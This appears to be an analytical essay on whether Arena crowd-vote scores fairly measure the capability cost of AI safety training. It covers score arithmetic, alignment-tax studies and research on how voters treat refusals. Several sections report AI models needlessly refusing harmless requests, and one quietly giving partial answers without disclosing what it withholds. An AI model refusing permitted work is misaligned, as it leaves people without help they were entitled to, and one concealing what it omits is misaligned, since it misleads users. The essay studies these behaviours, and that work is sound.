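# Do arena-style preference win rates fairly measure the cost of safety training?

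## How crowd votes become a model's score

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Suppose a developer gives a model safety training, and the new version scores 30 points below the old one. Whether that drop measures a loss of capability depends on what a point represents, which depends on how Arena calculates scores from votes.

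Safety training is any training meant to make a model decline harmful requests, act cautiously or resist misuse. Developers mostly do it after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a huge body of text. They show the model examples of the behaviour they want, or reward it for answers that reviewers approve of, and this adjusts the numerical weights that produce its answers. Robustness fine-tuning is safety training aimed at tricks and pressure, such as a harmful request presented as fiction or a user who keeps insisting. It rewards the model for behaving as it would have without them. The weights that safety training adjusts also produce the model's answers about cooking and calculus, so the training could make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers call this loss the safety tax.

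Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, with annualized revenue of $100 million by June. Its text leaderboard of 18 November covered 422 models and about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

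### One comparison

Voters write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, put no ready-made questions on the site because they wanted varied prompts that resemble real use. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without names. Voters who cannot choose after the first answers can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking.

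Voters have no scoring rubric. Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold so many people to one standard, so they asked only which answer was better. The instruction in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide "which answer best fits your needs", so voters judge answers by their own purposes. That is sensible for most questions, but when a model ought to decline a request, the person who wanted the answer also judges the refusal.

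A vote doesn't record the voter's reason, either. The losing answer may have been wrong, long-winded, or a refusal, and the record looks the same in each case. Each vote also rests on little evidence. In the data Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters were comparing one answer from each model to a single question.

The 2024 interface gave voters who didn't want to pick a winner two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", and LMArena later described the same two options to its users. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses data in which over a third of the votes were ties, and develops ranking models that treat a tie as a separate outcome. A simpler and more common method is to count a tie as half a win for each side. "Both are bad" is harder to score because the voter is judging absolute quality, which a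 ranking built from comparisons can't represent. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of 128,287 released votes, a tie counts as 0.5 and a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Coding the same votes differently could produce somewhat different win rates, with most of the difference coming from prompts where neither model satisfied the voter.

### From votes to points

Arena fits its votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that closely resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Each chatbot gets a single number, R, and the chance that voters prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

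P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Fitting the model means choosing all the scores at once to make the votes people cast as probable as possible under the formula. The 400 and the base of 10 only set the size of a point.

If A is 30 points ahead, the exponent is −30/400, or −0.075. Ten to that power is 0.841, so A's expected win rate is 1/1.841, or about 54%. A claim that safety training lowered a model's score by 30 points therefore means that people shown the old and new versions side by side would choose the old one about 54 times in 100, roughly four more than in an even split. With a gap of 100 points, the win rate would be 1/1.562, or 64%.

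The same drop looks much worse as a change of rank, because the top models' scores are close together. On the list Arena published on 18 November, the leader had 1,526 points, and losing 30 would have moved it from first place to twelfth.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, the margins of error among the top ten range from ±3 points for a model with 84,188 votes to ±10 for one with 4,262. Even if both versions of our model had margins of ±10, the margin on the difference would be about ±14. Ranks are much less certain than scores. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above the model's own. By that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 (High), eighth in the Chinese report with 1,503 ± 3, could have been as high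 as third. The report also includes a standing note that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and does not measure absolute ability.

### Scores are relative

Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, as Chiang and colleagues point out, so the scale has no natural zero. Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step it calls purely cosmetic. A score of 1,500 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of the other models in the pool.

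This means that if every developer gave its models the same safety training and voters liked them all equally less as a result, the gaps between scores would stay the same and the leaderboard would not show the drop. A model's score also depends on how the other models respond. A model that refuses a certain kind of request loses few votes over it when its opponents also refuse, but may lose many when they comply. The same model could therefore score differently in two pools, with no difference in what it can do.

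The 54% above is also a prediction from the fit, and voters may never have compared the old and new versions directly. Arena can infer the gap between them from how each did against other models, but that inference is reliable only to the extent that the assumption behind it holds.

### One number per model

The scoring formula assumes that a single quality number for each model is enough to predict its win rate against every opponent. Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%. Each gap is 100 points, which puts A 200 points above C, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of votes. Real results may not fit this pattern. C might write poor code but answer the medical questions that A declines, and so beat A much more often than the formula predicts.

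Chiang and colleagues know that the assumption may be false. They answer that, with a suitable estimate of the error (the "sandwich" estimate), the margins of error stay valid in large samples even when the formula does not describe the votes exactly. This is a good defence of the margins, but it does less to support the interpretation of the scores, because each score is then a kind of average over very different prompts.

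An average score doesn't show whether safety training made a model less able or only made it decline more prompts. Suppose a new version scores 30 points below its predecessor. Its answers might be slightly worse on everything, so that it wins 46% of votes whatever the topic, in which case it has lost ability across the board. Or its answers might be as good as before on most prompts, where it splits the votes evenly, while it loses every vote on one kind of prompt that makes up only about one in twelve of the total. If it now declines those prompts, it may have lost no ability.

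The arithmetic also puts a rough ceiling on one popular explanation. In the early data, an automatic moderation filter flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. Had the new version lost every vote on those requests, and split all the others evenly with the old one, it would have dropped about 10 points. A fall of 30 would then have to come partly from prompts that the filter passed. Needless refusals could account for the rest, or a change of tone, or real ability loss, and the score cannot distinguish between them. (The filter was a crude instrument and the figure dates from January 2024, so this is a guide to magnitudes only.)

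### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use, with an exception for models due for release within two weeks. Arena gathers votes until a model's score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not pause or stop. The developer may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The score therefore reflects both the model and its system prompt, and a new version can be more cautious because its prompt was rewritten, with no safety training involved.

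Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a comparison, though Arena shows new and leading ones more often. To keep this from distorting the scores, Arena reweights the votes. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, each vote is weighted in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Arena says the scores stay unbiased however it sets these chances. The reweighting doesn't adjust for what people ask, so if they submit many coding prompts and very few requests for medical advice, the scores reflect that mix.

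The mix can shift when Arena changes its procedures. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models, and it began counting those votes on 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These comparisons have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and they contain no ties because Arena drops the ones that users skip. Arena also found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the one they had been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to keep it out of the scores. Style control does the same for features such as length and formatting. Any influence on voters that has no term in the fit stays in the model's score and is counted as quality.

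Developers can also test models on Arena before release. Arena lists the model under a code name and collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it first. It then sends the developer the results privately and takes the model down. A developer may test several variants. If one is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

A developer could test the 30-point claim privately by having the same crowd vote, in the same weeks, on two variants that differ only in their safety training. Outsiders can only compare successive public releases, which usually differ in much more than that. Releases may also differ in how many private variants the developer chose from. The top scorer among ten variants owes some of its lead to luck. Fresh votes after release should remove that part of the lead, but not the part that comes from suiting Arena's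 voters especially well. If the developer chose the old version from ten candidates and the new one from two, some of the 30 points may come from that difference in selection.

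## What counts as a cost of safety training

If the developer runs that private test on two variants that differ only in their safety training, and the safer one still scores 30 points lower, then safety training caused the drop. It could have done so in four ways: the safer variant may be less capable, may refuse harmless requests, may refuse requests it should refuse, or may write in a way that voters like less. These differ in who bears the cost and in whether anyone should want to recover the lost points.

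### Four ways to lose a vote

Ability loss is a drop in how well a model can do the tasks it attempts. If a model makes more algebra mistakes after safety training, everyone who uses it for algebra is worse off, and the mistakes don't make anyone safer. Developers can often reduce this loss without losing the safety behaviour, for instance by mixing general material into the safety training.

A needless refusal costs the person who made the harmless request. The model could have answered, so it has lost no ability. Training can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably, but some errors will remain, and the developer has to decide which kind to risk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from the company that makes the Claude models, is open about this choice. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it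 could release the model quickly, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer such errors but also a deliberately wide safety margin, because the model had become better at hacking. (These safeguards are separate programs that screen requests. A developer who trains refusals into the model itself faces the same choice.)

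Justified refusals are harder to classify. Someone who wanted a convincing phishing email and didn't get one has lost something and may vote against the model, but the people who would have received the email have gained. More training could win those votes back only by defeating the purpose of the safety training. Justified refusals can also hurt people with good intentions. A security engineer may need a working attack to test a company's own network, and a policy may still require the model to decline because it can't check who is asking. Anthropic responded by offering a second version, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. A refusal that is justified under Fable's policy would be needless under the policy for Mythos, so anyone who divides a drop in win rate between justified and needless refusals has to specify which policy they are applying.

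Changes of style or tone affect the prompts that the model does answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, and reported some of the new model's failures. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to hedge partly because they had told their raters to reward humility, and they expected that training on well-chosen examples could remove most of this hedging. The cost to the user is a less useful or more tiresome answer, although some people will want the caution.

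An evaluator who can sort the prompts by how the new version responded can do part of the split by arithmetic. Let n be the share of prompts it refuses needlessly and j the share it refuses justifiably. Let w_n, w_j and w_a be its win rates against the old version on needless refusals, justified refusals and answered prompts, with ties counting half. It then falls short of an even split by

n(½ − w_n) + j(½ − w_j) + (1 − n − j)(½ − w_a)

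In an invented example, a new version's rating is 30 points below the old version's, which puts its win rate 4.3 percentage points below 50%. If it refuses 3% of prompts needlessly and 2% justifiably, and wins one vote in ten when it refuses, refusals account for 2.0 of the 4.3 percentage points. The other 2.3 come from the prompts it answered, where its win rate must be about 47.6%. Even with real figures, the votes alone can't show whether those answers were worse or only stiffer.

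### How the safety tax became a subtraction

Researchers were writing about an "alignment tax" by 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the worry that a model made helpful, honest and harmless might be weaker than the raw model. To test this without safety training in the present sense, they placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each task and compared results with and without them. They reported the results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the conversations, while the two largest did better. On a test of predicting missing words, models of all sizes did slightly worse. The tax could therefore be a loss or a gain, depending on the model and the test.

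Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer loss, one of the first published examples of an alignment tax. They had people rank GPT-3's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Yet people comparing the two models' answers to customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, which would be a gain of about 300 points on Arena's scale.

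When the researchers mixed the original kind of training text back in, the model recovered most of what it had lost and overtook GPT-3 on the common-sense test. The raters' preferences hardly changed. They saw different prompts from the test questions and had little chance to notice the recovery, which is why it is difficult to judge a model's ability from their votes.

By 2026 the idea had become a formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

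tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on some general evaluation, and "before" and "after" refer to safety training. The formula doesn't fix the evaluation, and their own results show how much depends on it. They trained a small Llama model from Meta on 10,000 safety examples. It lost ten points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it lost one. It gained almost two points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The same training therefore had a tax of ten points, one point or less than nothing.

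The "before" model is also a choice. Sun and colleagues define it as the model fresh from its training on general text, but their experiments start from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A different starting point could give a different tax. They don't attribute the whole loss to damaged abilities, and they list badly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks among the other possible causes. Part of the loss does seem to come from safety training interfering with general skills. When they removed the part of each change to the model's weights that would disturb those skills, the model regained about three of the ten points it had lost on IFEval.

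Other researchers have filled in Φ differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's initial training text and reported a "safety tax" of at most four percentage points on the average of seven benchmarks. An average lets a gain in one subject offset a loss in another. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) covers models trained to decline questions they can't answer. Two language models rated the helpfulness of answers on a ten-point scale before and after this training. For one training method, the ratings went from 8.62 to 8.61 with one judge and from 5.56 to 5.54 with the other. The test requests were for things like summaries and creative writing, not the factual questions that the models had learned to decline. This is a reasonable way to check for damage elsewhere, but it leaves out any loss to users from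 the new refusals, which an arena would include.

An arena score can also serve as Φ. A 30-point drop in that score is then a safety tax of 30 points under the definition, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost ability.

### A test of fairness

A measure of ability loss is fair if two models of equal ability get the same expected score however they differ in safety behaviour. "Expected" means averaged over the luck of which prompts and voters a model draws. If S(a, b) is the expected score of a model with ability a and safety behaviour b, fairness requires

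S(a, b) = S(a, b′)

for every a and every pair of behaviours b and b′. This is a minimum requirement. A measure that gave every model 50 out of 100 would be fair and useless, so a good measure must also fall when ability falls.

If one of two identical copies of a model sits behind a filter that declines some requests with a stock sentence, the requests that pass the filter still get answers of the same quality. Because the copies have the same weights, they have equal ability, and a fair measure would score them equally.

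Suppose the filter declines a share f of prompts, and voters who see its refusal beside the other copy's answer choose the refusal with probability w. On all other prompts the copies split the votes evenly. The filtered copy's win rate is

(1 − f)/2 + f·w

which is f(½ − w) below an even split. The shortfall is zero only if the filter never acts or voters like its refusals exactly as much as answers. With f at 5% and w at 0.1, the filtered copy wins 48% of votes and sits about 14 points below its twin. If voters preferred the refusals, it would score higher than its twin, again with no difference in ability. Arena scores fail the fairness test in either case.

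As a product, the filtered copy is less capable, since nobody can get certain answers out of it, and a buyer may care about nothing else. But the developer could restore every lost point by removing the filter, which would not be possible if the model had lost the ability to do algebra. The thought experiment shows only that a drop can occur without any loss of ability. Real safety training changes the weights, so a given drop may still involve some.

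Anthropic has come close to running this experiment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the next pair in the same way. Unlike the imagined filter, Fable often passes a flagged request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, drew attention to the gap between the 5.1 pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could occasionally produce such a gap, but Anthropic attributes it in a footnote to the tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened.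 According to paddo, none of the task areas was cybersecurity. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task where the safeguards intervened.

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers can therefore be unfair too. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that when outside testers evaluated Fable 5, the model refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered every prompt, so the score measured its performance rather than Fable 5's. Anthropic reported in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the two models scored about the same when the safeguards were not triggered.

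### From a lower score to lost capability

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They treat a benchmark score as evidence about capability and warn that the score can fail to reflect it. Concluding from a drop in arena score that a model lost capability requires four premises.

Votes may not track model quality. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons from crowd workers and fitted chess-style scores to them. The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and they blamed the voters' limited instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Arena's voters bring their own questions and may care more about the answers, but today's models are also much harder to tell apart.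 If Arena's voters also miss real differences, a steady score after safety training is weak evidence that the model has kept its abilities.

**The prompts are the ones that matter.** Arenas have a good case here because users write the prompts, which avoids a mismatch found in public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, the staples of public benchmarks at the time, made up about 18%. But an arena can still miss a serious loss. If a version became useless at medical questions, which make up 2% of the prompts, and lost every vote on them, its rating would fall about 7 points. A margin of error of ±10 would hide that drop, even though those are the only prompts that matter to a hospital.

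**Nothing but ability changed.** I would be surprised to see anyone defend this premise once it is written down.

 

Treating a drop in win rate as a loss of capability assumes that the model otherwise behaves the same before and after safety training. Safety training is meant to change behaviour, so this assumption is false if the training worked at all. It is most secure when the training had no effect, but then there would be no drop to explain. An evaluator can come closer to meeting the assumption by comparing the two versions only on prompts that both answered, though differences in tone would remain.

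**The other models are a fixed yardstick.** Even when the old and new versions face the same opponents, the size of the gap depends on how strong those opponents are. Return to the filtered copy, let the filter decline 5% of prompts, and assume that a refusal always loses:

| Opponents | Win rate without filter | Win rate with filter | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger | 20% | 19% | 11 |
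| Equal | 50% | 47.5% | 17 |
| Much weaker | 80% | 76% | 41 |

The filter is the same in every row, but it penalizes the model more against weak opponents because the model would otherwise have won most of the votes it gives up. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for this kind of penalty, so the fitted score falls somewhere between these figures, depending on which opponents the model faced.

### Preference as the target

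A defender of arenas can accept all of this and still argue that refusals are a real cost. Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs, and a refusal leaves a need unmet even if the model could have answered. A measure that ignored refusals would overrate a model that declined half of what people asked. Refusals can also become a safety problem. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to choose models that are more capable but unaligned, and users frustrated by refusals have much the same reason to leave. If they move to a less careful competitor, the refusals that drove them away protect nobody. Developers therefore have good reason to want to know how often refusals might drive users away, and votes are a direct way to find out.

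This is a good argument for measuring satisfaction, but it supports only claims about satisfaction. The filtered copy's 14-point deficit shows that voters liked it less. Treating that deficit as a loss of ability would be wrong, and would lead the developer to repair undamaged skills instead of making the filter more accurate. The votes can establish that users choose the new version 46 times in 100, but a claim that safety training made the model less intelligent needs a different kind of evidence.

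Arena votes also reflect only the satisfaction of the person who typed the prompt. Askell and colleagues pointed out that being helpful to a user conflicts with being harmless to others when the user wants help with something harmful. If a user asks for a phishing email, the person who would have received it doesn't vote. A justified refusal can lower a model's score, with no credit for the harm it prevents.

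## How voters treat refusals

The examples above assumed that a refusal wins about one vote in ten, with ties counting as half a win. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how often refusals win in real Arena votes. Counted the same way, refusals on ethical grounds scored 28.5%, mostly from ties and very little from voters who preferred the refusal.

### Finding the refusals

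Pasch started with 57,477 released Arena comparisons of models from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 49,938 in which the voter saw one answer from each model to a single prompt. In longer conversations, users may have argued with a refusal or rephrased the request before voting, which makes the vote harder to interpret.

Pasch searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and found them in about 6,700 pairs. Pasch then hand-labelled the 3,500 answers in 1,750 of these pairs, using five categories. An ethical refusal declines the task for moral, legal or safety reasons. A technical refusal declines it because the model lacks the information or ability, for example to give today's gold price. Ethical and technical disclaimers raise the same concerns but still attempt the task, and every other answer is "normal". An answer that declines and then suggests a legal alternative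 counts as a refusal.

Pasch trained a text classifier on these labels and ran it on all 99,876 answers. It correctly labeled 88% of the held-out test examples. Its errors probably make refusals look more popular than they are, because ordinary answers it mislabeled as refusals would still win at ordinary rates.

| Answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
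| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons overall and 4% of those against normal answers. Answers with ethical disclaimers won 27% of their comparisons against normal answers, whereas two normal answers compared with each other would each win roughly a third. The overall win rate for disclaimers was slightly higher than for normal answers, probably because many of them faced refusals, since a prompt that makes one model add a warning will often make another decline.

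The raw rates could mislead if the models that refuse most are also weak in other ways. Pasch therefore ran regressions that control for which two models were competing, what kind of answer the opponent gave, how long both answers were, and how closely each matched the wording of the prompt. In these, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing by 32.0. The main table gives the change in ties as +0.5 points, but the appendix gives +5.5. The main table almost certainly contains a misprint, because the changes in wins, losses and ties must sum to zero, and they do so only with the appendix figure.

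### From refusals to arena points

With ties counting half, an ethical refusal changes the expected result of a comparison by

−0.375 + 0.055/2 = (−0.375 − 0.320)/2 ≈ −0.35

so each refusal costs about a third of a vote. Suppose that after safety training a model refuses three more prompts in every hundred. Its win rate falls by 3 × 0.35, or about one percentage point. Near an even match a percentage point is worth about 7 arena points, so the model's score falls by about 7.

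The raw rates in the table suggest a smaller penalty. Normal answers score 0.36 + 0.31/2, or 0.515, and ethical refusals score 0.285, a gap of 0.23. That is probably too low, because refusals tend to come up on prompts that the other model also refuses, where an answer would have won most of the votes. The regression adjusts for this, but its estimate may also be too low because it compares refusals with normal answers of the same length. Real refusals are usually shorter, and Arena's voters prefer longer answers. In an even match, a refusal can lower a model's expected score by at most half a vote.

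| Extra refusals per 100 prompts | Points lost at 0.23 per refusal (raw rates) | Points lost at 0.35 (regression) | Points lost at 0.50 (every refusal loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 16 | 24 | 35 |

By the regression's estimate, a model would need to refuse about 12 more prompts in every hundred to lose the 30 points in our running example. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers, so even a model that had never refused before would end up refusing more than four times as often as the average model of 2023 and 2024. A very cautious model might do this, but for most models a 30-point drop must have some other cause as well.

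The calculation assumes that the new refusals replace normal answers, that the model's other answers stay as good and as likeable as before, and that voters today react to refusals as they did in 2023 and 2024. It also assumes that the opponents are about as strong as the model. Against much weaker opponents, each refusal loses the model more points, as in the earlier example of the filtered copy.

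The refusal rate also has to come from the prompts that people bring to Arena, because safety benchmarks concentrate on difficult requests and their refusal rates are far too high. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers prompts about biological research, leading models refused 30.2% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts classed as benign. If one Arena prompt in a hundred resembled these and a model refused a third of them, it would lose less than one point. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Adding answers that complied only in part, along with a few that didn't respond to the prompt, raises the 30.2% to 47.3%. In Pasch's scheme, many of the partial answers would probably count as disclaimers, which lose far fewer votes than refusals. In the regression, an ethical disclaimer loses about 0.09 of a vote.

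### Is the penalty a bias?

By the fairness test above, any penalty voters give refusals is a bias if the score is supposed to measure ability. If the score is supposed to measure user satisfaction, it should reflect that penalty.

Voters could still be unfair in a narrower sense if they penalize ethical refusals by more than the missing answer is worth to them. Pasch's comparison with technical refusals comes closest to testing this. Someone who asks for a gold price and someone who asks for a rude joke both get nothing if the model declines, but in the regression a technical refusal loses the model about 0.19 of a vote and an ethical one 0.35. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves and find it moralizing or paternalistic.

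That may well be true, but the gap also has a more mundane explanation. The two kinds of refusal occur on different prompts and compete with answers of different value. When a model says it can't look up the gold price, its opponent probably can't either, so the opponent's answer may be out of date or made up. But when a model declines to write a rude joke, its opponent may simply write one. Voters who cared only about getting a useful answer would therefore punish the ethical refusal more. The regression accounts for whether the opponent gave a normal answer, but not for how good that answer was. As Pasch acknowledges, the votes come without reasons, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

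Pasch also checked whether voters were more forgiving when the request was inappropriate, using an OpenAI moderation tool that Chiang and colleagues had used to screen Arena's conversations. The tool flagged the prompts behind 796 of the 2,655 ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch concludes that voters accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate.

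The gap between flagged and unflagged prompts could arise even if voters had no sympathy for refusals of harmful requests. Refusals of flagged prompts tied 45% of the time, against 38% for refusals of other prompts, and the figure was 51% where the tool detected a request for illicit help. Both models will often decline a plainly harmful request, which leaves the voter little to choose between. A refusal also has a much better chance of winning against another refusal than against an answer. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing only refusals that faced normal answers, which Pasch's breakdown by flag doesn't do.

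The breakdown by topic also needs some caution, because one or more of its rows may be copying errors. Refusals won 15% of the time on illicit requests and 5% on violent or sexual ones. But the rows for violent and sexual prompts have identical win, loss and tie rates, although one covers 234 refusals and the other 42. The two rows for illicit requests are also identical to each other.

None of this shows which refusals were right. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and Pasch describes many of these as light-hearted jokes, questions about cheating in video games and similar requests. But that figure doesn't measure how many refusals were needless, because the tool detects certain kinds of content and doesn't apply the model's policy. It can miss a harmful request in innocent wording, and it can flag a violent fictional scene that the model should have written.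 Someone would have to read each prompt and apply a stated policy to separate the justified refusals from the needless ones.

### The wording of a refusal

In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of added length. Pasch takes this as a sign that people appreciate an explanation or an alternative. However, the same increase in length raised the win rate by 7.9 points across answers of all kinds, so most of the benefit may not be specific to refusals. Length made no clear difference for technical refusals. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation.

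An experiment can test wording more directly, because the researcher decides who sees which refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots. The questions were harmless on the surface, and the researchers assigned a motive for each. A participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper, or as a criminal who wants to destroy evidence. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, in five styles:

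- a direct refusal, with no explanation
- a refusal that gives a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers something related
- partial compliance, which discusses the topic in general terms, leaves out anything that the user could act on, and never mentions that it is holding back
- a full answer

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales right after reading it. The average ratings were:

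| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by less than a point over a direct refusal, while partial compliance raised it by two points. Participants also considered full answers to be the most ethically appropriate response overall, even though half of the full answers went to people with a malicious motive.

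Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment much preferred a full answer to a direct refusal, but a refusal lowered their ratings less when their motive was malicious. Compared with a full answer, it lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and by about 3.0 when it was malicious. For ethical appropriateness, the drops were 3.1 and 1.7. Zheng and colleagues report the opposite, that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones. The figures here come from adding up their regression coefficients, which mean little individually because of how the experiment was designed. In one group, the chatbots answered every harmless request and refused every malicious one, and in the other they did the reverse. A regression therefore can't separate the effect of having a malicious request refused from the effect of being in the first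 group, but the sums of the coefficients still give the average rating in each condition.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to Arena. Participants were role-playing and saw one response at a time, so they never compared a partial answer with a full one. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. One was "How do vaccines work?", which almost anyone would find absurd to refuse, so the experiment is mostly evidence about needless refusals. Partial compliance may also please people because they don't notice that the model has withheld something, and a developer might reasonably prefer a frank refusal even if it loses votes.

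Zheng and colleagues then looked at whether training pushes chatbots towards the wording people prefer. They tested five reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses too. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusal styles. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several reward models ranked direct refusals at the top, although participants had liked them least. The reward models' rankings also differed on 440 questions that look harmful on the surface, where two ranked the full answer first whatever the motive and others ranked it lower. Nine chatbots the researchers tested rarely used partial compliance, as one would expect if training had rewarded other styles.

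Refusals from more recent models don't seem much gentler. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Apologies and other softening phrases were uncommon, and many refusals criticized the request. The models differed a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, 92% of refusals gave an ethical reason, while 92% of those from GPT-4o gave none.

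Two developers could therefore apply the same refusal policy to the same prompts and lose different numbers of votes, because one model's refusals are worded more tactfully. If a new version's score falls after safety training, part of the fall may come from blunt wording, which the developer could improve without changing what the model refuses.

### Newer votes

The models in Pasch's study are now several generations old. The latest votes Arena has publicly released run from 17 April to 24 July 2025 and cover 53 models, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed that release together with an earlier one. They removed everything not in English, as well as prompts with a correct answer, such as maths and coding questions.

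Pasch had decided in advance to look for refusals, but Movva and colleagues used a program to find how paired answers tend to differ. They had a language model describe each difference in words, then estimated how well each one predicted the vote among answers of equal length. Of the 22 differences that the language model could describe reliably, "refuses user's request" had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points.

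This confirms that voters in the newer data also disliked refusals, but the 31 points can't be compared directly with Pasch's 37.5, because Movva and colleagues left out ties and measured the gap between the win rates of answers that refuse and answers that don't. A gap of 31 points means that the refusing answer wins about 35% of decided votes and the other answer about 65%. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8 of every 59 decided votes, or 14%. At first glance, voters seem to have become much more tolerant of refusals.

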